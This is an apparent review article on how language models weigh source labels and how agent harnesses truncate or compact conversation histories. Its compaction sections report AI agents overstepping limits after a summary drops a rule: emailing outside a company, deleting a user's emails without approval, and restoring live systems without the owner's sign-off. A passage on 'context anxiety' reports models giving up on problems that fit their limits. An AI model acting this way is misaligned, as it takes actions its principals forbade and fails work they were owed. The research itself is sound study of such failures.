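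They also tested real news. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose among articles from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models often chose right-leaning articles that now carried a left-leaning or centrist name. Measuring political bias from the original choices alone would therefore have confused a preference for certain views with a preference for certain publishers. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

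Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested twelve models as search agents that choose products, hotels and research papers. They identified the websites each model tended to prefer or avoid. They then paired items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site, and swapped the web addresses and site names but kept the descriptions unchanged. Each item appeared under both sites and in both positions. The figures below are the increase, in percentage points, in how often a model chose an item when it carried the preferred site's name.

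| Model | Products | Hotels | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.8 | 2.5 | 16.1 |

Llama 4 Scout's figure for hotels could be due to chance, but the same model responded strongly to shop names, so labels may have little effect on a model in one task and a large effect in another. The figures are also higher than they would be for a typical label, because the researchers chose sites for which each model already had a clear preference.

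In ordinary searches, the agents sometimes chose a worse item from a preferred site. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose exactly one of them. The agent chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site (the median over models and tasks). The rate was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

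The names account for only part of this. Showing the web addresses and site names raised the average preference score of preferred sites by 5.8 points and lowered that of avoided sites by 5.9. Some preference remained when the names were hidden, so the items probably also differed in ways the list of requirements did not capture.

Such preferences can arise from an imbalance in the training data. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. When the same shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good. The models developed no preference when each shop had the better product equally often in training.

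### Several pages from one origin

Source labels can also reveal that several texts are not independent. If five web pages give the same date but all took it from one anonymous forum post, they provide no more evidence than the post does. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models detect this. It contains 100 invented claims, each supported by five pages whose citations lead back to one weak source, and 96 matched cases with at least two independent primary records. A model fails when it presents a claim from a weak source as established fact.

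Seven of the twelve models failed on 29% to 96% of the claims, and the other five failed on 5% or fewer. Those five still accepted most of the well-supported claims, so their low failure rates weren't simply the result of noncommittal answers.

A model could have a low failure rate without following the citations, because the original source often admitted to guessing. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote 100 more pairs in which every page used the same neutral style. The two versions of each pair differed only in two citations, which determined whether the pages had one origin or two. The last two columns show in how many cases the model called the claim established.

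| Model | Failures with an openly weak origin | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 5% | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 89 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100 | 100 |

Only the first three models changed their answers sharply when the citations changed. Sonnet and Haiku had done well in the main test because they reacted to the wording of the weak source. GPT-4.1 could usually trace the citations but seldom used what it found when it wrote an answer. When asked directly, it identified the single origin in 91 of the 100 cases, but it called the claim established in 89 cases.

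An explicit label was far more effective. When an editor's note on one of the pages said the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source, no model failed on more than 4% of the claims.

The models also followed incorrect labels. In another experiment, one model read the pages and recorded whether the sources were independent. A second model then wrote the answer from only a summary and this record. When the record was right about a weak claim, the second model called the claim established in none of 236 cases. When the record wrongly listed the sources as independent, the second model called the claim established in 159 of 164 cases. It could not check the record against the pages, so the mistake was in the record and not in the decision to trust it.

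### When a label deserves weight

Kawada and Kellis compare their models with an ideal reader who updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose a source is right with probability r, and its errors are spread evenly over k wrong answers. When the source proposes an answer, the reader should multiply the odds of that answer against any particular alternative by

k · r / (1 − r).

A question with ten options has nine wrong ones, so k is 9. A source that is right half the time multiplies the odds by 9, and a source that is right one time in ten multiplies them by 1, so its answer carries no information. Even a mediocre source therefore deserves some weight when there are many wrong options. A label is useful to the extent that it helps the reader estimate r, the probability that the source is right, so it is reasonable to give a calculator's result more weight than a hunch.

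By this standard, much of what models do with labels is sensible. In tests by Khan and colleagues, models chose a paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was medicine, but 19% when it was computer vision. They were less consistent about other credentials. Some treated a news outlet's age differently depending on whether the label gave its age in years or its founding date, although the two are equivalent.

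A label should influence a model less once the context contains the information the label stood in for. Many of the product listings in Song and colleagues' study lacked a price, and agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop by saying that it was usually cheap. When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both listings, the five models they tested chose the preferred shop 3 to 28 percentage points less often, but Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.5-27B still chose it about 90% of the time. Some of the remaining preference may be reasonable, because a shop's name can also indicate reliable delivery or honest descriptions, but choosing a product that meets fewer of the user's requirements is harder to justify.

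The content can also give a reader reason to doubt a credible-looking source. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated the same quantity. In one scenario, an analyst put customer retention at 49% while the others put it at about 82%. The analyst described a sound method but, in some versions, also reported a confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide. That is impossible with the sample of 2,400 customers, which would give an interval about 4 points wide.

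They measured the analyst's influence as

weight = (ŷ − c) / (a − c),

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the others. An estimate of 55% in this example gives a weight of 0.82. Across three scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the lone dissenting source a weight of 0.68 when its statistics were valid and 0.67 when they were impossible. For GPT-5.4 the weights were 0.58 and 0.48. On average, impossible statistics added about three-quarters as much influence as valid ones.

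When Pradhan and Goley showed the models only the analyst's claim about the retention figures and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of their reviews. In the discussion, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the interval only 12% to 29% of the time, and even then they often relied on the analyst. The models mostly missed a harder statistical error in marketing data even when shown the claim alone, so that scenario tests their knowledge more than their use of it.

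Giving the six models a checklist of exactly which statistics to check had mixed results. Opus and GPT-5.4 became more selective, though they also trusted good evidence somewhat less. Opus gave impossible statistics 0.39 less weight and valid ones 0.18 less, while GPT-5.4 gave them 0.22 and 0.04 less. Two other models gave more weight to both kinds of statistic. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist made models sceptical of everything instead of helping them discriminate, which is too harsh for Opus and GPT-5.4.

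Forged labels are a different problem because a model may be unable to detect them even by reading carefully. Suppose the kettle customer pastes a paragraph into her message under the heading "From the shop's returns policy", and the paragraph allows 90 days for returns. If the harness puts the real policy in a user message under the same heading, the model cannot tell from the form of the two passages which is genuine. Kawada and Kellis argue more generally that if the same text could have come from either of two sources, a model cannot identify the source from the text. Anyone who can write that text also gains the extra weight that the model gives to the more trusted source.

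Their remedy is to establish the source outside the context. A tool can sign its output with a secret key, and the harness can check the signature before passing the output on. The harness would also have to keep users from imitating the label it gives to checked text, for example by putting the label where only the harness can write. A valid signature would show that the shop's system supplied the policy, but not that the policy was up to date.

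## Cutting the history to fit the window

A label can help only if the labelled text is still in the context. When a conversation exceeds its token limit, the harness may truncate it by removing part of the history so that the rest fits.

Suppose the shop's assistant can look up orders and policies, and each context can hold at most 1,000 tokens. By the time the customer asks whether she can send the kettle back, the history has reached 1,520 tokens. Here are four ways to cut it, with the number of tokens each leaves.

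| Message | Uncut | Drop the oldest | Drop the oldest, keep instructions | Clear old tool results | Shorten tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's instructions | 200 | – | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Customer: bought on 2 May, used once | 30 | – | – | 30 | 30 |
| Assistant: request for the order record | 20 | – | – | 20 | 20 |
| Tool: order record | 550 | – | – | 10 | 250 |
| Assistant: confirms the date, offers help | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
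| Customer: how long is the warranty? | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Assistant: request for the policies | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tool: warranty and returns policies | 550 | 550 | 550 | 550 | 250 |
| Assistant: explains the warranty | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Customer: can I send it back? | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,520 | 720 | 920 | 980 | 920 |

Dropping the oldest messages removes the shop's instructions first, so a harness may protect them. The harness also has to keep each tool request with its result. With a limit of 1,280 tokens, dropping one message at a time would remove the request for the order record but leave the record. The coding agent in *FrogNano* (2026) avoids this by dropping an assistant message together with its tool calls and their results.

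The assistant's confirmation again preserves the purchase date. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) treats such repetition as a privacy problem. If a user says she lives in Paris, later replies can preserve that fact after her message is gone.

Clearing replaces an old tool result with a short stub. Shortening usually keeps the beginning of each result, so if the returns policy comes after the warranty, the model loses the rule it needs. Claude Code also keeps the beginning when it shortens files of task instructions, so Anthropic advises users to put the most important instructions near the top. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes another option, in which the harness saves the full result to a file and gives the model a preview and the file's location.

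### Discarding stored attention states

The software that runs a model stores two vectors per token in each layer, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to process the whole context again for every new token. The key determines how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value holds the information they receive from it. Window attention saves memory by keeping these vectors only for the most recent tokens. If it kept 1,000 tokens, the cut would fall in the middle of the order record in the kettle conversation.

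*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed that dropping the vectors for the first tokens can break a model. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept vectors for only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept those for the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

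The explanation lies in how a model turns attention scores x into weights:

wᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

Attention weights always add up to 1, so a model must attend to some tokens even when none are useful. Xiao and colleagues argue that models learn to direct this attention to the first tokens, which all later tokens can attend to. They call these tokens attention sinks. If the first token scores 5 and 100 others score 0, the first gets 60% of the attention and the others get 0.4% each. Cutting the first token raises each of the others to 1%, so the model takes in two and a half times as much from tokens it would mostly have ignored.

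The StreamingLLM method keeps the vectors of the first four tokens along with the recent ones. This keeps the output stable but doesn't let the model recall the discarded text. Newer designs can remove the need for an attention sink. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), gated attention does this by letting part of the network output nothing.

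A harness that cuts messages does not cause this kind of breakdown, because the model processes the shortened text afresh and the first tokens of that text can act as sinks. Errors that follow ordinary truncation are usually caused by missing information.

### What truncation loses

In *The Sleeping Agent*, Kyrkewood (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 questions about ten dialogues averaging about 16,000 tokens, with the context limited to 4,000. Truncation kept the first session and the most recent text, while a "sliding window" replaced older text with a summary.

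The headline accuracies are 17.1% for truncation, 23.8% for the summarising window and 70.6% for the full dialogue. The full-dialogue figure covers only two of the ten dialogues, while the others cover all ten. It also seems to include trick questions that the others leave out, since its 299 questions match the total for those two dialogues with trick questions included. Combining Kyrkewood's separate results for the two dialogues gives a fairer comparison.

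| Questions | Truncation | Summarising window | Full dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dialogues, no trick questions (1,501) | 17.1% | 23.8% | not tested |
| First two dialogues, all questions (299) | 38% | 41% | 70.6% |

The loss is still large, though smaller than the headline figures suggest. The trick questions favour short contexts, because a model gets credit for saying it has no information. On questions about when something happened, truncation scored 19% and 32% in the two dialogues, while the full text scored 74.5% overall.

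In *Context-Agent*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in 405 shorter dialogues that each ended in a task, such as producing a travel plan. Keeping only the last four turns cut GPT-4.1's task completion from 86% to 55.2%, and three other models lost 21 to 26 points. The dialogues were designed to change topic and revise earlier requests, so old turns might matter more in them than in an ordinary chat.

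Coding agents can lose much less, because they can often read a file again. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, gave four models 500 real software problems. If the harness removed nothing, a run failed when its context outgrew the window. With a 32,000-token window, clearing old tool results raised Mistral-Medium-3.5's success rate from 12.6% to 64.4%. With a 128,000-token window, clearing made little difference (68.6% with it, 67.4% without). Nemotron-3 550B scored 51.4% with clearing in the small window and 65.2% in the large one, so heavy clearing may still lower the success rate of some models.

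Across all the methods tested, including summaries, managing the history raised scores by an average of 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window but only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. Most of the benefit came from preventing runs from overflowing the window.

Shortening tool results can lose evidence even when the context window has plenty of room. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults from records of a Linux system's activity. No prompt filled more than 5.75% of the window, yet the harness cut a third of all tool results at a fixed length. Among the cut results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in 4.7%, because of their order in the text.

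Moving the list with the culprit past the cut did not lower accuracy, although Sehgal and colleagues had predicted that it would. The agent found the culprit in all 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without cuts, but needed a median of 76 tool calls instead of 53. The culprit was a process so active that it also appeared in other results. In a record from a real system with a less conspicuous culprit, the agent succeeded in none of five runs with cuts and three of six without, a difference that could be due to chance.

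### When 5% of the history is enough

*Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) seems to contradict these losses. Two models chose which of four replies best suited a user, based on a conversation history of about 157,000 characters. Hayashi and Shin split the history into sentences, ranked them by similarity to the current request, and kept the top ones in their original order. The models' accuracy on 180 questions was as follows.

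| Context | Share of history | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Beginning only | 5% | 30.0% | 31.1% |
| First half | 50% | 36.1% | 48.3% |
| Most similar sentences | 5% | 40.6% | 54.4% |
| Everything | 100% | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| Only the passage that reveals the preference | 1% | 58.9% | 70.0% |

The results are compatible because the effect of cutting depends on which part of the history the harness keeps. Kyrkewood's truncation kept about a quarter of an average dialogue, but chose it by position. In Hayashi and Shin's test, the first 5% contained the relevant passage for at most 6.7% of questions, while the similar sentences included at least part of it for 61%. The full history was also a modest baseline, since both models did 15.6 points better with the relevant passage alone. With 180 questions, the lack of a significant difference doesn't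 prove that 5% of the history works as well as all of it.

Similarity is an imperfect guide to relevance. When users had asked the assistant to forget a preference, keeping only the similar sentences scored 16.7 points lower than keeping the full history, because the filter could keep the preference and drop the request to forget it. In Hu and colleagues' dialogues, keeping three to five similar turns gave DeepSeek-V3 a completion rate of 41.5%, no better than keeping the last four turns. Keeping the current line of discussion in full and summarizing the rest gave 69.3%, compared with 64.3% for the full history.

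### Longer contexts without any cut

Keeping the whole history can also hurt performance. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The strongest models could still find individual facts almost perfectly, but did much worse on tasks that required the whole input. Some models' scores fell by up to 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

One task was to track balls under cups as the cups changed places. This gets harder with longer inputs because they contain more swaps. Another task was to predict a chess player's next move from earlier games. Longer inputs should help here because they provide more games as evidence, but performance on tasks of this kind also declined at long lengths.

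Other tests also found that accuracy fell with longer inputs. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a drop for all 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B invented answers to 54% of questions about things absent from the documents, up from 42%. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and a model called Jev all lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens.

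### Whether models notice a cut

An agent may detect that information is missing but not the reason. *CocoaBench* (2026) describes one that had to compare drug trials across 47 papers. The harness silently removed the agent's early findings. The agent noted that results were "missing", fetched them again, and repeated this until the run stopped at turn 71.

A note telling the model that text was cut can help, especially if it suggests what to do. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 518 such notes in recordings of coding agents. The agent's next action narrowed the query 76.9% of the time after notes that suggested a step such as a narrower search, and 44% of the time after notes that only reported the cut. There were only 50 notes of the second kind, and they may have appeared in different situations from the others.

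A model may not use removed text even when it can retrieve it. Fan and colleagues saved cleared tool results and gave models a tool for retrieving them. In more than half of the test settings, no model used the tool, and having it did not raise success rates. In one set of logs, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, found no case where a coding agent asked for the rest of a long tool response, though logs from two other teams did contain such requests.

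### Behaviour near the limit

"Context anxiety" is a behaviour in which a model acts as if it is running out of room in its context window when it is not. Two studies measure it differently.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the number of moves doubles with each added disk. Other models then checked the reasoning for statements that the solution would be too long. After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, attempts with such statements were 15.3 percentage points less accurate. Correct attempts with such statements were 54% longer than correct attempts without them.

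The models sometimes gave up on problems that fitted within their limits. Giving up in this way accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Igbinedion and colleagues attribute it to poor estimates of length. Models that mentioned length overestimated the tokens they had used by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. This does not show that overestimation caused the failures, because the researchers asked for the estimates after the attempt, and a model may be more likely to mention length when an attempt is going badly.

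The training results are somewhat stronger evidence that the behaviour can change. After fine-tuning on correct solutions without such statements, gpt-oss-20b made them in 12% of five-disk attempts instead of 28%. Its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, which is only two more problems out of 30. Fine-tuning on all correct solutions, including those with such statements, lowered accuracy to 46.7%.

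In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) measured when models shorten their own history. They showed four models how full the context was and let them replace parts of it with summaries. When told to wait until the context was 85% full, most models first summarized close to that point, and Claude Opus 5.5 almost never summarized. Without that instruction, Opus first summarized at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token budget, and Kimi K3 at 29%.

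Shortening early was not always harmful. At budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro without the instruction scored about 8 points lower than they did with a harness that summarised automatically at 80%, but Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no comparable loss. When a warning appeared near a 64,000-token limit, Opus usually stopped and answered, while the other three usually freed up space and kept working.

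## Summaries that replace the history and the instructions they lose

Compaction replaces old messages with a summary instead of deleting them. This preserves the gist of a long session, but what counts as the gist depends on the model that writes the summary.

Suppose the kettle customer writes early in a long chat, "Don't start a return until I confirm." She means this as a standing instruction, one that holds for the rest of the session. Much later, the harness replaces the chat with a summary. It records that she bought a kettle on 2 May, has used it once and can return it until 1 June, and that the next step is to arrange the return. The summary is accurate but leaves out her instruction, so if she then writes "go on", wanting to hear her other options, the model may start the return.

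### How a working agent compacts its history

Claude Code compacts the conversation automatically as the context approaches its limit. Users can trigger compaction earlier and say what the summary should focus on. According to Anthropic, the summary covers the user's requests, the main technical concepts, important files and code, errors and their fixes, pending tasks and current work. It leaves out full tool outputs and the model's intermediate reasoning.

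The harness then puts some material back, so whether an instruction survives depends on how it entered the context.

| Material | After compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged, because it is not part of the message history |
| Main project instructions and the model's saved notes | The harness reloads them from disk |
| Instructions tied to particular files or folders | Gone until the model reads a matching file again |
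| Task instructions ("skills") that the model has used | The harness reloads up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total, dropping the oldest first |
| Recently modified files | The harness rereads up to five, but gives only the location of a file over 5,000 tokens |
| What the user typed during the session | Only what the summary includes |

OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a service that compacts the context on the company's servers when it passes a threshold set by the developer. The result includes an encrypted item, which the developer can't inspect to see whether an instruction survived. The new context can also include some earlier messages in their original form. A discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes documentation stating that all user messages stay word for word and that the encrypted item replaces only replies, reasoning,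 tool calls and tool results. In that case, an instruction typed by the user would survive, but a rule the agent had read in a file might not.

Developers who use Anthropic's API can request a summary at any time, set a token threshold or supply their own summariser, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. The default prompt, which AWS's *Compaction* reproduces, calls for anything that would help the model continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention rules or constraints. The prompt in Pi, which the open-source agent OpenClaw uses, includes a section for the user's constraints and preferences. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, compacts by default when the context window is 90% full and can first warn the model to save important content to a memory tool.

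Most harnesses then continue from the summary, so the next compaction summarises a context that already contains a summary. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, explain that returning to the full history each time would be too expensive and slow. With Claude Fable 5, turning an 800,000-token history into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. They also note that Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

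Most coding sessions have no compactions, but some have several. In a public collection of 8,058 sessions, SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* found at least one compaction in 4.4% of Claude sessions and 17.4% of Codex sessions. Sessions with at least one averaged 2.3 with Claude and 4.2 with Codex. About 79% of compactions came after a tool result, while the agent was working, rather than after a new user message. TraceLab inferred compactions from drops of at least 64,000 tokens near a session's peak length, so it would miss smaller ones.

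### Rule-breaking before and after a summary

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow a rule after compaction. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A series of ordinary tasks followed, and then a request that would break the rule. The model had to answer with a tool call, and a program checked whether the call did what the rule prohibited. Chen defines decay as

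decay = v(summary, r) − v(full history, r),

where v is the probability of a violation and r is the same request in both cases.

The test covered seven models and nine rules, with three runs of each combination. No model broke a rule when it had the full history. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1. When the rule had never been in the context, the models did what the rule prohibits in 47% of sessions. On average, then, compaction removed almost two-thirds of the rule's effect.

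DeepSeek broke the rule in more sessions after compaction (59%) than when it had never received the rule (37%). Chen concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. But with 27 sessions per condition, the difference is six sessions and could be due to chance.

A language model judged whether the summaries for five of the models still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary omitted it. Chen had planted text in two-thirds of these sessions to make the summary omit the rule, so the share of summaries that omitted it does not show how often this happens in ordinary use. When three judges voted on 81 sessions, the violation rates were 0% with the rule and 40% without it.

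Chen also checked whether the length of the history could explain the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen removed the rule from a summary, and never when Chen put it back.

### The summariser and the agent

One model can write the summary and another can act on it. Chen tested every pairing of three models on five rules, with 15 sessions per pairing. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule.

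| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had looked robust in the main test, but it broke the rule in about half of the sessions when it worked from another model's summary. Its earlier success therefore came mostly from writing summaries that kept the rule. The agent also matters. When both worked from DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude, so Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent is too strong.

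A different harness can also change the result for the same model. GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 sessions with the summarising component of LangMem, a memory library for agents.

### Company rules and general safety norms

Five of Chen's nine rules were specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit of $100 or a requirement to write emails in English. The other four were general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Decay averaged 50 percentage points for the company rules and 6 for the safety norms.

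Even if summaries omit all rules equally often, losing a company rule can change a model's behavior more. Training already makes models reluctant to disclose a social security number, so losing the written rule against it changes little. But a model can learn a particular company's spending limit only from its context.

Decay also depended on where the rule appeared. In a test of company rules on three models, decay was zero when the rule was in a system message that the harness kept intact instead of summarizing. It was 50 points when the rule was in a user message, 45 in a memory entry and 33 in tool output. Builders can therefore avoid this problem by putting rules in the system prompt, provided the harness preserves it, but rules from users and retrieved documents usually can't be added there.

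Chen deliberately set a tight word limit for the summaries, which probably raised the headline rate. In a separate test with 300-word summaries, 88% of rules survived and agents broke the rule in 7% of sessions. With 15-word summaries, 23% survived and agents broke the rule in 28%. But the main test used only one compaction. In another test, violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four, about the average number in the Codex sessions that had any compaction.

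### The inbox experiment

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that OpenClaw had begun deleting emails from her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a similar test in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They asked gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox of 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but not to act until told to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using Pi's prompt. After that, a scripted user wrote only phrases such as "Keep going" and never approved a deletion.

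The researchers took 20 sessions to the point of compaction and continued each one five times, using a different phrase each time. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations.

Only a quarter of the continuations started from a summary that kept the instruction, even though Pi's prompt calls for the user's constraints. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations without the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%).

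The 100 continuations share only 20 summaries, so they are not 100 independent tests. Wang and colleagues also had no sessions that continued past the same point without compaction, so some of the increase could have come from the model being further into the task. Comparing summaries that kept the instruction with those that lost it avoids the second problem, but only five summaries kept it.

### How many instructions survive

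Wang and colleagues then built a larger test, CONPACT. They wrote 15 standing instructions, such as using metric units or showing each command before running it. They added each to the first user message of 50 histories in each of three settings: chat, tool use and online research. Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long. GPT-5.4 judged whether the instruction was still present after compaction.

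An average of 17% of the instructions survived across very different methods. Two of these methods, keeping the last five turns and deleting individual tokens with a small model, retained almost none of the instructions. Four combinations of open-weight model and prompt averaged 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50% on histories of 220,000 tokens. The table shows the share of instructions that survived with two of the summarisers.

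| Summariser and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The chat results may exaggerate the problem. Wang and colleagues built each 100,000-token chat history from about 128 separate conversations on related topics, so a summariser might treat an early instruction as part of a finished conversation, although the instructions began with "For the rest of this session". In a more natural test, the researchers used 126 constraints that people had written in reports of software problems, along with the coding sessions that followed. No method retained more than 28.6% of the constraints.

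Shorter histories lost fewer instructions, with retention reaching about 90% in tool-use sessions of 10,000 tokens. Longer histories were compressed into summaries of nearly the same length. With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens about a 10,000-token session and 631 about a 100,000-token one.

The same summariser also retained more of the instructions that came later in the history. In a 100,000-token tool-use session, it kept 36% of those from the start, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. Unlike in many retrieval tests, the middle had a higher score than the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that retention depends on an instruction's distance from the request for a summary, which comes last. In support of this, halving the history raised retention at the start to 59% but left it almost unchanged at the end.

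### From retention to behaviour

To test whether models still followed the instructions, Wang and colleagues asked them to choose between two actions, only one of which complied. They define

effective retention = (c_summary − c_none) / (c_restated − c_none),

where c is the share of compliant answers. The three values come from a summary of a history that contained the instruction, a full history that never contained it, and a summary with the instruction added at the end. For tool-use sessions summarised by gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt, this gives

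(58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 / 52.2 ≈ 24%.

The model chose the compliant action 58.5% of the time after compaction, but it would have done so 46.1% of the time without ever seeing the instruction.

Some of the remaining loss occurred without compaction. Even when the full history still had the instruction at the start, compliance was only 65.1% (36% by the same formula). Much of the gap therefore comes from the instruction being far back in the context instead of just read. By Chen's definition, the decay here is only 6.6 points.

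The two-option questions may understate the effect of compaction. For six of the instructions, Wang and colleagues also let the model write its own reply or tool call. Compliance was 73.4% with the full history and 31.8% with the summary, a drop of about 42 points. On the two-option questions for the same six instructions, compliance dropped by about 17 points.

### When the summary keeps the limits

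*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of summarising from the effect of losing a rule. It tested five models on operations tasks in which some actions needed approval. In one task, the model could prepare to restore an earlier version of a live system but needed the release owner's approval before restoring it. The models worked from the full history, a summary that kept the limits on their authority, or a summary that left those limits out.

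| Context | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0 of 100 |
| Summary with the limits | 0 of 100 |
| Summary without the limits | 87 of 100 |

The loss of the limits therefore explains the violations, and shortening the history does no harm by itself in these tasks. The 87% is not an estimate of how often compaction causes violations in practice, because the researchers removed the limits deliberately, put the agents under time pressure and chose four kinds of task that had already produced many violations. Across all ten kinds of task they chose from, the rate without the limits was 62%. They also reused earlier runs for the first and third conditions.

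Even when the limits stayed in the context, Ying and colleagues found unauthorised actions in 9% of runs on a separate set of six kinds of task.

### What a summary can preserve

A summariser has to choose what to keep before it knows what the user will ask next. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this makes summarising the history equivalent to a known problem in communication theory. In that problem, Alice knows the history and sends Bob one message, then Bob receives a question and must answer it using only the message. For a given set of questions and a given error rate, the shortest summary that is sufficient to answer them is exactly as long as the shortest message Bob would need.

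A simple case shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a history contains n independent yes-or-no facts and the user may ask about any of them. These facts have 2ⁿ possible combinations. If two combinations led to the same summary, they would differ on at least one fact, and the model would answer a question about that fact wrongly for one of them. A summary that allows no errors must therefore have at least 2ⁿ possible versions, which takes n bits.

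Tirmazi and colleagues also prove that writing a new summary can take less space than selecting parts of the history. If the task is to record which of n possible items occurred, a summary can use one bit per possible item, while keeping the items that occurred can take log₂ n bits each. If n is 1,024 and every item occurred, the summary takes 1,024 bits and the kept items take 10,240.

These are limits on information, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model can write or read the best possible summary. It also covers only one compaction at a time, and it doesn't apply if someone chooses the question after seeing the summary.

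Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it that later questions would ask only whether an address was on the list. With the full list in context, its error rate was 2%. After compaction through Anthropic's API, the rate was between 50.5% and 55.5% in three runs, no better than guessing. The summaries contained about 14,000 bits, less than one per address. In them, the model described the general character of the list and acknowledged that the summary could not store it. Even the best method using that many bits would have made errors on about a quarter of the questions, and a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such lists, on about a third.

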